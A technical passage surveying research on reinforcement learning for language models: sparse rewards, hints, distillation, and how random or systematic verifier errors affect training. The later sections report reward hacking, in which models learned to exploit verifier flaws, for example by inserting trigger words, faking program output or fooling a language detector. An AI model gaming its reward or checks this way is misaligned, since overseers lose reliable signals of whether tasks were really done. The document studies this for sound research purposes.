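*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, addresses this weakness by changing the reward during training. The researchers wanted tasks that no model could have seen before, so they turned an old puzzle game, Manufactoria, into a small programming language. Each program sorts robots by the sequence of coloured tape they carry. One kind of instruction removes a colour from the front of the tape and routes the robot based on that colour, and another adds a colour to the end.

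In the main set of puzzles, the program had to accept the tapes that contained a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only programs that passed every test made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but the improvement stopped after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of programs passed all the tests.

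The researchers then trained the model from the partial-credit run with the strict reward. For about 450 steps, or roughly 345,000 attempts at 768 per step, fewer than 1% of programs passed. Then the pass rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The researchers call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period of training with no apparent progress.

Partial credit got the model to produce occasional complete solutions, and training with the sparse reward then taught it the rest of the skill. This approach failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed every test.

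Keeping successful programs and adding them to later groups made the jump come sooner, but the model then took longer to reach its final level than with ordinary GRPO. Programming suits this approach because a test suite provides partial credit with almost no extra work, whereas in mathematics somebody has to grade the intermediate steps.

### Starting from part of an expert's solution

Shortening the task can also produce successes. If an expert supplies the first six steps of the ten-step problem, the model succeeds once in 16 attempts instead of once in 1,024, which gives a pass-or-fail reward successes to reinforce. It is hard, though, to get the model to succeed later without the expert's steps.

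Qu and colleagues developed such a method, called Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE). For each hard problem, they take a human-written solution and look for the shortest opening section that lets the model succeed at least once. They put this section in the prompt as a hint, with an instruction to continue from there. Half of the training prompts include a hint, and the other half are the same problems without one. Training reinforces only what the model writes, not the human-written text in the hint.

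The table gives pass rates after several kinds of training. HMMT is an American mathematics competition, usually harder than the AIME. No test included hints, but the hard set consists of the training problems.

| Training | Hard set, one attempt | Hard set, best of 16 | AIME 2025, one attempt | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Rewards, hard problems only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
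| Rewards, hard problems with and without hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Imitation of the full expert solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Rewards, hard problems and about 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| The same mixture, with hints added | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Hints helped most where interference had been worst. With about 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, hints raised the pass rate on the hard set from 2.2% to 14.0%. They improved competition scores less, and the AIME score hardly changed.

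Imitating the full solutions did more harm than good, even though they contain far more information than a pass-or-fail reward. People write short, polished solutions, while the model reasons at length and checks its work. The researchers attribute the harm to this difference, saying that copying the human style disrupted the model's own way of solving problems. Experts could write out their reasoning in the model's style instead, but the researchers consider this too expensive.

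Going back over earlier work may also explain how the model learns to solve problems without hints. The model often restates the hint in its own words before continuing, and training reinforces the restatement along with the rest of a successful attempt. When the researchers told the model not to repeat or paraphrase the hint, it solved more problems with hints but fewer without them.

Longer hints do not help more. In *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, giving the first quarter of every solution reduced the number of unsolved problems no faster than giving no hints. The method also needs a written solution for every hard problem and a model that can understand that solution. Most training problems already have such solutions, but Qu and colleagues expect that hints may not be enough when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires.

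### Written criticism

A score for every step can show where a mistake happened without showing how to correct it. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* therefore argues that dense rewards solve only part of the problem. In one of its examples, a baker whose cake gets 4 out of 5 does not learn that the judge wanted more cherries.

Their own method, Feedback Descent, uses written comments. An evaluator, which can be a person, a program or a language model, describes what is good and bad about a candidate. A language model then acts as editor. It reads the best candidates so far together with all the comments and writes a revised version, which goes back to the evaluator.

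One test of Feedback Descent was designing drug molecules, which chemists can write as strings of letters. Two candidates for one protein had overall scores of 5.037 and 4.236. A list of their properties was more useful than the scores because it showed that the higher-scoring molecule had better general properties for a drug but bound to the protein less well. It bound less well because it lacked a basic amine, a chemical group that the other molecule had, so a sensible next step was to add one. On average, Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer runs of the binding simulation than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing molecules.

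However, Feedback Descent changes the text, not the model's weights. It produces a better molecule or prompt, but the model is no more skilled afterwards, except that it can reread the accumulated comments. Criticism could still help training if it led to successful attempts that a reward could reinforce. Sun and colleagues tried something close to this in the Manufactoria experiments. When a program failed, they added the failed tests to the model's text and let the model continue. The sudden improvement came earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often kept its wrong solution even after seeing the evidence against it.

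Useful criticism also needs an evaluator that can identify why an attempt failed. A simulation can easily list a molecule's properties, but finding the error in a failed proof may take almost as much skill as writing the proof.

### A teacher that scores every token

In the simplest form of distillation, a student model learns to imitate text that a teacher model has written. The student gets feedback on every token, but it never practises recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher's text does not contain them.

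On-policy distillation avoids this by letting the student write the attempts. The teacher reads each one and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the resulting advantage for a single token:

advantage = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student goes wrong at step 7 by writing a plus sign, to which it gave a probability of 40% and the teacher only 2%. The advantage is ln(0.02/0.40), or about −3.0. If the teacher had given the plus sign 80%, the advantage would have been about +0.7. The first six steps can have positive scores even though the final answer is wrong, so the student can learn from a group in which every attempt fails.

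This saves a great deal of computation. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Qwen3's developers reported better results than with reinforcement learning in about a tenth of the computing time. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* gives the figures as 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab reports in *On-Policy Distillation* that it reproduced Qwen3's result with a fraction of the computation reinforcement learning requires. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists MiMo and GLM-5 among the other models whose developers use the method.

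However, the teacher must already have the skill, and somebody must pay to train that teacher. Distillation can pass on a skill cheaply or combine the skills of several models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, learned from more than ten specialised teachers, according to Hugging Face. But if no model can do a task, the first model to learn it needs another source of feedback.

A teacher's scores can also be wrong, even when the teacher does well on its own solutions. Once the student has made a mistake, the teacher has to judge a continuation of text that it would probably never have written. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that the teacher's guidance gets worse as the student's attempt goes on. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher's scores as a kind of reward and argues that researchers need to check them on text written by the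 student.

Self-distillation needs no stronger teacher because the same model is both student and teacher, but as the teacher it also sees the correct solution. Some of the benefit may come from how a worked example changes the teacher's behaviour, rather than from the solution making its scores more accurate. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) instead showed the teacher a different problem with its solution, along with a warning that the example was not a hint. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, still improved on three competition tests.

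### Whether sparsity was the obstacle

Clay and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, prevent models from learning behaviour they almost never produce. When they changed only the reward on the AIME problem, the final pass rate rose from 10.2% to 92.2%. But the dense reward was more frequent than the sparse one and also contained information about how to solve the problem, just as the score for the film quotation depended on its exact wording. The experiments therefore cannot separate the benefit of more frequent feedback from the benefit of being led towards a known answer.

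One of their comparisons points to the second. They first fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-1.7B on a set of quotations, a fifth of which were the target. This raised its success rate from 0.48% to 14%. Training with the sparse reward then raised it to 98.7%, about twice the rate reached by training the original model with the dense reward.

Dense feedback can also fail. Prakash and Buvanesh reran one of their step-level methods on the large network, using helper models that solved 65% or 85% of the problems. About half of the steps now received a positive or negative score with one helper, and 60% did with the other. The model still never solved the task, and its answers often turned into repeated words or characters. The researchers suspect that the helpers solved the problems too differently from the model for their scores to suit it.

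Adding an equal number of smaller networks, with five branches of five nodes, did work with the ordinary pass-or-fail reward. The model learned the smaller task and then the large one. Networks with two branches of five nodes did not help, because the model learned to explore only two branches. Networks with five branches of two nodes did not help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single connection.

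An easier task may help only when it calls for the same method as the harder one, which would reconcile this result with the finding that easy problems hold back hard ones. The Manufactoria experiments support this explanation. Instead of giving partial credit, Sun and colleagues tried training on simpler puzzles first. Puzzles about recognising other patterns led to near-complete success on the main set, but equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as digits of a number did not.

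A pass-or-fail reward was therefore enough once the model had begun to succeed by a method that also worked on the full task. Sparse reward was an obstacle because it could not produce those first successes. Partial credit, hints and easier tasks sometimes produced them. Whether they did depended more on what the model practised as a result than on how often it received feedback.

Qwen3-8B never learned the quotation, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct never solved the harder Manufactoria puzzles, even with partial credit, but neither failure proves that the model couldn't learn the skill. Qwen3-8B learned the quotation perfectly after fine-tuning on examples of it, so its earlier failure came from where it started and how the reward guided it, not from a lack of capacity.

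## What random errors in the reward cost

A verifier that is often wrong can still train a model to give right answers. As long as the errors are random and a correct attempt is more likely than a wrong one to be rewarded, the average update favours correct attempts, even if most rewarded attempts are wrong. The errors weaken the signal, so the model needs more attempts to learn the same thing. Researchers disagree about whether the errors also lower the model's final performance. In experiments, the drop in performance has ranged from almost nothing to complete collapse.

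### Why the average update still favours correct attempts

Suppose that a verifier rejects 10% of correct attempts and accepts 20% of wrong ones. A correct attempt earns the reward with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.2. The difference between the two is Youden's index:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Here J is 0.7, and a perfect verifier has a J of 1. When J is 0, correct and wrong attempts earn the reward equally often, so the verdicts contain no information about correctness. When J is below 0, wrong attempts earn the reward more often than correct ones.

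Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show how J enters the training signal. If the true reward is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, then, averaged over the verifier's errors,

average reward = J × true reward + false-positive rate

This gives 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 for a correct attempt and 0.2 for a wrong one. The 0.2 is the same for every attempt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean, leaving the true signal multiplied by J.

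Now suppose the model has a pass rate of 10% and makes 1,000 attempts. The verifier rewards 90 of the 100 correct attempts and 180 of the 900 wrong ones, so only a third of the rewarded attempts are correct. But the average reward across all attempts is 0.27, and correct attempts average 0.63 above this and wrong ones 0.07 below it. With a perfect verifier, these gaps would be 0.90 and 0.10, so the verifier's errors shrink both gaps to 70% of that size.

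At a pass rate of 1%, the verifier rewards 9 correct attempts and 198 wrong ones out of every 1,000, so only about 4% of the rewarded attempts are correct. Training makes those 198 wrong attempts more likely and the other 792 less likely, and the second effect is slightly larger. On average, a wrong attempt scores 0.007 below the mean reward, while a correct one scores 0.693 above it.

This works only because the errors are random, so that no particular wrong approach gains from them in the long run.

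GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which false positives raise when successes are rare. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the resulting gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards the verifier actually gives. At a 10% pass rate, σ is 0.30 with a perfect verifier and 0.44 with the faulty one. The gap therefore falls from 3.33 to 1.58, which is 47% of its size with a perfect verifier. If σ had not changed, 70% of the gap would have remained.

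### How many more attempts the model needs

A weaker signal is harder to pick out from chance variation. Suppose that one way of solving a problem succeeds more often than another, by a difference d. Under a faulty verifier, the rates at which the two earn rewards differ by only J × d. The chance error in an average of n rewards is about σ/√n. For the difference to stand out, J × d has to be several times larger than that error, which means that

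attempts needed ∝ σ² / (J² × d²)

If σ stays the same, halving J quadruples the number of attempts.

The same factor appears in a classical result on learning from mislabelled examples. In 1988, Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied a learner that picks, from a list of rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest examples. They proved that when a share e of the labels is flipped at random, a number of examples proportional to 1/(1 − 2e)² is enough to reach a given accuracy. If a verifier errs at the same rate e in both directions, J equals 1 − 2e.

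The table applies these formulas to the verifier with 10% false negatives and 20% false positives. The last two columns compare it with a perfect verifier.

| Pass rate | Rewarded attempts that are correct | Advantage gap | Attempts needed to detect a small difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 70% | 2 times as many |
| 10% | 33% | 47% | 4.5 times as many |
| 1% | 4% | 17% | 34 times as many |

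The same verifier therefore does far more harm on hard problems than on medium ones. With groups of eight attempts, a 1% pass rate and a perfect verifier, 92% of groups contain no success and leave the weights unchanged. With the faulty verifier, 84% of groups produce an update, and about nine in ten of those contain no correct attempt. The updates from these all-wrong groups push the weights in random directions, which cancel out only over many steps.

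### Whether noise changes where training ends

Rad and colleagues wanted to know whether noise only slows learning or also changes the outcome. They modelled a single question that the model answers with one of a few recurring approaches, some right and some wrong. They ignored chance variation and followed the average update. In the simplest version, the share of wrong answers, p, changes over training time t as follows:

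dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and p is the share of wrong answers. The other factors after the minus sign are never negative, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is above 0, p falls to 0. If J is 0, p stays constant apart from random drift. If J is below 0, p rises to 1. When every answer is wrong, p is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so again learning cannot start until the model gets an answer right.

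From this equation, Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J affects the rate of learning but not its "fate". They estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. The number of steps grows by a factor of 1/J, rather than 1/J², because the equation leaves out chance variation. The equation therefore suits runs where each step averages over a great many attempts. With fewer attempts per step, the factor moves towards 1/J².

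False negatives also slow the end of training in a way that J does not capture. Once nearly every attempt is correct, a verifier that never rejects a correct attempt gives nearly every attempt a reward of 1. The standard deviation of the rewards is then tiny, and dividing by it magnifies the penalty on the few remaining wrong attempts. False negatives give some correct attempts a reward of 0, which keeps the standard deviation from shrinking and so prevents this magnification. The share of wrong answers falls as 1/t² without false negatives and as 1/t with them, where t is training time. Cutting that share tenfold at this stage therefore requires training about 3.2 times as long without false negatives and 10 times as long with them. False positives have no such effect, because few wrong attempts are left for the verifier to accept.

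The equation also leaves out the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. With the penalty, training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull toward the reference. A smaller J weakens the pull of the reward, so the model settles closer to the reference. Rad and colleagues derive this as an extension of their model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove it with a different analysis in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, but they emphasize that noisy rewards make accuracy converge to a strictly lower level, and that more training cannot make up the difference.

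How much lower depends on the weight of the penalty, β. In El Mansouri and colleagues' analysis, the odds of a correct answer at the end of training are approximately

final odds = reference odds × exp(J / (β × σ))

If the reference model has a pass rate of 10% and β is 1, a perfect verifier raises the final pass rate to about 45%, and the verifier with J = 0.7 raises it to about 31%. Many developers use a much weaker penalty. Cai and colleagues set β to 0.001, which gives a final pass rate of almost 100% with either verifier. In this formula, the weaker verifier meaningfully lowers the final pass rate only when the penalty is strong, so this effect can hardly explain losses in runs with a weak penalty or none.

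### What the training runs found

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, using groups of eight attempts and no KL penalty. They ran the real unit tests, then flipped the verdicts at random with chosen probabilities. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows the average of five runs for each setting.

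| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Progress changed direction at J = 0, as predicted. At J = 0.7, the model gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 with perfect verdicts. The experiment doesn't show what happens in the long run, because each run stopped after 1,410 steps and a lower score at that point could mean either slower learning or a lower final level. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about which it is.

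With J fixed at 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The basic equation explains this better than the late decay rates the paper cites, which would make false negatives more harmful. The model got most problems wrong, so false positives could affect far more of its attempts than false negatives could. At its starting accuracy, the advantage gap J/σ is about 1.56 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives. Which error is worse therefore probably depends on how accurate the model already is.

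Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a larger tolerance for random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each, and rewarded the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, they randomly selected some of the groups and inverted every test result in them, making a new selection each time a problem came up. With correct results, the average score rose from 48.7% to 89.0% late in training. It reached 88.4% with 20% of groups inverted and 87.0% with 30%.

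The 95% intervals for these differences are wide, running from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.2 at 30% noise and from a loss of 2.9 to a gain of 1.8 at 20%. They cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 validation problems, and would be wider if they also accounted for the choice of problems. Plesner and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found a safe level of noise.

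At a 40% error rate, the score fell by 8.4 points to 80.6%. J drops from 0.4 to 0.2 as the error rate rises from 30% to 40%, which quadruples the number of attempts needed to detect a given difference, so a steep fall is not surprising when the length of the run is fixed. The model became less reliable but could still solve the problems. At its best, it wrote completely correct programs 75.6% of the time, compared with 81.4% after clean training, but given 16 attempts at each problem, it solved just as many at least once.

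At 50%, J is 0, but the best scores in those runs still averaged 59.9%, well above the starting point. They improved because Plesner and colleagues had left intact a separate penalty for answers without a block of code, so the model could still learn to present its code properly. Some of the improvement in the other runs may therefore also have come from format rather than better programming.

Results on mathematics vary much more between models. In an experiment described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, an older algorithm from which GRPO descends, and inverted the rewards for whole questions. The model started at 4.82% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and reached 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with rewards inverted on 40% of questions. At 50%, it learned nothing, so the gains came from the reward and not just from the process of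 training. Much of the improvement was probably in answer format, because the starting score was so low.

Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were inverted for only 30% of questions. J was 0.4 in that run, twice its value in the Qwen run that succeeded. The equation for p doesn't predict this collapse because it treats each question separately. A real model uses the same weights for every question, so a series of bad updates may damage abilities it needs for all of them.

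El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments show a similar spread. Gupta and Joshi put the losses from random flips at 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. These runs used a KL penalty and a fixed length but left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update. When the researchers restored the limit in a short test, the accuracy of the noisy runs rose by about 6 points. Part of the loss may therefore have come from a set-up that let single wrong verdicts move the weights too far.

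### Single attempts and whole groups

The experiments with the smallest losses all inverted the rewards for whole groups or questions. Plesner and colleagues compared inverting whole groups with inverting single attempts, both at a rate of 10%. Qwen3 8B's best score was 90.0% with clean rewards, 89.1% with whole groups inverted and 86.4% with single attempts inverted. For GLM4 9B, a model from another developer, the corresponding scores were 90.5%, 90.0% and 86.6%. J was 0.8 in all the noisy runs, so J alone cannot explain the difference.

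The arithmetic of GRPO suggests an explanation. When every reward r in a group becomes 1 − r, the standard deviation stays the same and every advantage changes sign. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average advantage is

0.9 × A + 0.1 × (−A) = 0.8 × A

where A is the advantage with clean rewards. The signal shrinks by J and by nothing else. A group in which every attempt succeeded, or every attempt failed, still produces no update, because its rewards remain equal.

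Flipping the reward on single attempts breaks up groups whose attempts would otherwise all receive the same reward. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct but the verifier rejects one. That attempt receives an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven receive +0.38 each, although all eight deserved the same reward. With 10% flips, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one flipped attempt. The problem gets worse as the model improves, because more groups consist entirely of correct attempts, and any differences in reward within those groups are errors. At a pass rate of 90%, J/σ is 62% of its clean value when the flips affect single attempts, compared with 80% when they affect whole groups.

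Plesner and colleagues do not regard this as proof that one kind of noise is generally worse than the other. Each of their single-attempt figures comes from only one or two runs.

This makes the encouraging results less reassuring. A verifier that crashes at random on individual programs produces the more harmful kind of noise. A wrong answer key affects a whole group at once, but it does so every time that question comes up, whereas in these experiments the affected groups changed at random and the errors averaged out.

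### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a verifier errs, they can adjust the rewards. Cai and colleagues tested two ways of doing so. The first, the backward correction, solves the formula for the average reward to recover the true one:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

In their main experiment with artificial noise, they used 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, which again makes J 0.7. An observed reward of 1 becomes about 1.29, and a 0 becomes about −0.14. A correct attempt gets the higher value 80% of the time and the lower one 20%, for an average of exactly 1. A wrong attempt averages exactly 0.

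The correction makes the average reward accurate but doesn't restore the information that the errors destroyed. Dividing by J enlarges the random variation along with the signal, and when J is close to 0 the corrected rewards vary so much that they can destabilise training. The correction also requires knowing both error rates, and false-positive rates can be hard to estimate.

The second method, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, here 0.2. It gives each rewarded attempt a weight equal to that rate (+0.2) and each unrewarded attempt a weight of that rate minus 1 (−0.8). The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct attempt and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for a wrong one. On average, the weights therefore directly lower only the probability of wrong attempts. Because probabilities must add up to 1, correct attempts gain what the wrong ones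 lose.

Neither method has any effect if a developer feeds the corrected rewards into GRPO. Both only shift or scale the observed rewards by a constant, and GRPO removes such changes when it computes advantages by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the advantages.

To estimate the false-negative rate during training, they used a small language model to recheck a random tenth of the answers that the main verifier had rejected. Suppose the verifier accepts 300 answers and rejects 700, and the small model overturns 5 of the 70 rejections it rechecks. That suggests about 50 of the 700 rejected answers were correct, so the verifier rejected about 50 of 350 correct answers, a false-negative rate of 14%. The method assumes that the main verifier rarely accepts a wrong answer, which is reasonable for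 a program that compares answers with a key.

The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, with rewards from such a program. In the third column of results, the recheck only changed the rewards of the answers it overturned. In the fourth, it also supplied the rate for the forward correction.

| Model | Untrained | Program only | With recheck | With recheck and correction |
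|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction improved on the uncorrected program by 1.4 to 2.4 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated and corrected for the error rates of existing reward models, and report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code.

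It is less clear why Cai and colleagues' correction helps. According to their analysis, the uncorrected average update already points in roughly the right direction, so the correction mainly changes the size and variability of the updates. The correction also replaces GRPO's usual advantages, so the comparison tests both changes together. Some of the gain may come from no longer dividing by the standard deviation, which would stop a single false negative from getting a very large advantage in an otherwise uniform group.

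Whatever the mechanism, the correction sometimes prevented a large drop in performance. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in training, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with noisy rewards and no correction. With either correction, it stayed at about 74%. If noise only slowed learning, we would not expect a drop like this.

Cai and colleagues also tried errors that were not fully random. They kept false positives at 20% but set the false-negative rate at 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. With J at 0.75 or 0.35, depending on the format, the model should still have improved, only more slowly. Accuracy reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. But both corrections remove only the average error. If the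 verdict depends on a feature other than correctness that the model can learn to produce, some bias remains, and it is larger the more closely the errors follow that feature.

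## Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A systematic error, unlike a random one, can favour the same wrong approach every time. If a verifier rewards wrong attempts that have a certain feature, training makes that feature more common, and the verifier's error rate rises even though the verifier hasn't changed. Even a very low error rate measured before training can therefore be a poor guide to how training will end.

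### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose a model writes a certain word, the trigger, in 1% of its attempts, and solves the problem in 20% of the others. Attempts with the trigger are always wrong, but the verifier accepts all of them. The verifier makes no other mistakes. Before training, it accepts only 1.2% of wrong attempts, and its Youden's index is 0.99, close to the perfect score of 1.

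An attempt with the trigger always earns 1, while an ordinary attempt earns 0.2 on average, so training shifts probability towards the trigger. In a simple model of this process, each step multiplies the trigger's odds:

new odds = old odds × exp(k × (average reward with trigger − average reward without))

Here k measures how far each step moves the model. The odds start at 1 to 99 and double at regular intervals as long as the difference in reward stays at 0.8.

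| Doublings of the odds | Attempts with the trigger | Wrong attempts accepted | Average reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.2% | 0.21 | 20% |
| 5 | 24% | 29% | 0.40 | 15% |
| 10 | 91% | 93% | 0.93 | 2% |

A developer who watched only the average reward would think training was going well. Youden's index falls to 0.07 but never below zero, so the rule for random errors would predict improvement throughout.

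The example leaves out that ordinary attempts also improve. If they reached a pass rate of 90% while the trigger was still rare, the difference in reward would shrink to 0.1, and the trigger's odds would take eight times as many steps to double. But the same trigger word works on every problem, which gives it an advantage over correct solutions.

If a model triggers an error in the training signal in only one attempt in a million, it might never be rewarded for it in a whole training run, just as it might never be rewarded for a correct solution that rare.

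### Reward hacking before verifiers

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing verifiers for defects before training, credits Dario Amodei and colleagues with identifying reward hacking as a concrete problem in AI safety. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the usual sign is that average reward rises while performance on the real task falls.

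Developers who trained models on human preferences knew the problem well. In an interview with the podcast TalkRL, from around 2022, Schulman said he worried more about consistent biases in people's ratings, such as a preference for longer answers, than about noise, because a large noisy data set can be as good as a smaller clean one. He also said that a model could exploit some of the reward model's flaws after only a little reinforcement learning. Developers then collected new comparisons of the model's latest answers, refitted the reward model to them and continued training.

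In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived scaling laws for this effect, which they called reward model overoptimisation. Gupta and Joshi cite their work for the point that a model trained against a learned substitute for the real goal will eventually overoptimise the substitute. They argue that RLVR is new in that developers often treat the substitute as exact. Developers who trust a verifier this much have no reason to keep refitting it.

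### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) inserted errors they chose into a perfect verifier, so that they could compare the faulty rewards with the true ones throughout training. The task was arithmetic on three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generated new problems for every training step.

The team used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 problems per step. They set the difficulty so that both models started at a pass rate of about 20% and reached about 90% when trained with correct rewards. The table shows the average pass rate on 500 new problems after training.

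| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
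| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly than with correct rewards but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then stops well short of that level. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes almost to zero. The labels are approximate. For example, OLMo3's result counts as a delay even though its accuracy ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random.

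Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid whatever caused them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so it rejected almost all correct answers at first. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3 added repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. A model can adapt like this only if it can change the feature that causes the rejection. If a verifier rejected every answer to questions in one subject, the model could learn nothing from those questions.

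The plateaus occurred instead because almost all attempts came to earn a reward of 1. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, it was accepting nearly every wrong attempt by about step 50, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped. When the team halved the accepted range to cover only answers above the right one or only those below it, the initial error rate was lower, but so was the final accuracy, especially for OLMo3. The one-sided range probably taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

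A plateau and a collapse also differ in what the model can still do. After training with "Certainly" as the trigger, Qwen3 solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, close to the 91.0% it reached after clean training, so it mainly fell short in how reliably it solved them. With "python" as the trigger, it solved only 4.0%, compared with 86.2% before any training, so the false rewards had destroyed an ability the model already had.

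### Why one word did more harm than another

The two words had such different effects because the models learned more than the words themselves. With "Certainly" as the trigger, Qwen3 began its answer with the word and then solved the problem as usual. With "python", it wrote a short program and then made up its output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

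conditional advantage = average true advantage of the attempts that contain the trigger

They compute it with the perfect verifier. It is positive if attempts with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group, and negative if they tend to be worse.

To test whether it predicts the outcome, they used three-token phrases as triggers, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's attempts. They did a separate training run for each of the 30 suitable phrases with a positive conditional advantage, and for about as many with a negative one. Four examples show the pattern.

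| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |

Rewarding "reason step by" led the model to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was rarer, and the model stopped writing it while it learned the task. The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct solutions, and training plateaued.

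Gupta and Joshi summarise these results as the loss following the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The four examples do not fit this well. In the order of the table, the products are about −0.017, −0.008, +0.011 and +0.033, and the second lowest belongs to the best result. Egashira and colleagues treat conditional advantage and initial frequency as separate factors, which fits better. The sign of the conditional advantage shows whether the behaviour helps or hurts, and the frequency of a harmful behaviour affects whether it spreads or dies out.

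How often a trigger is rewarded also matters. When "python" earned its false reward only 80% of the time, Qwen3's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. A trigger rewarded half the time earns more than ordinary attempts that succeed 20% of the time, but less once they succeed more than 50% of the time. This difference in reward is a more likely explanation than Gupta and Joshi's, which is that the conditional advantage was too low. Conditional advantage depends only on the true rewards, so rewarding the trigger less often does not lower it.

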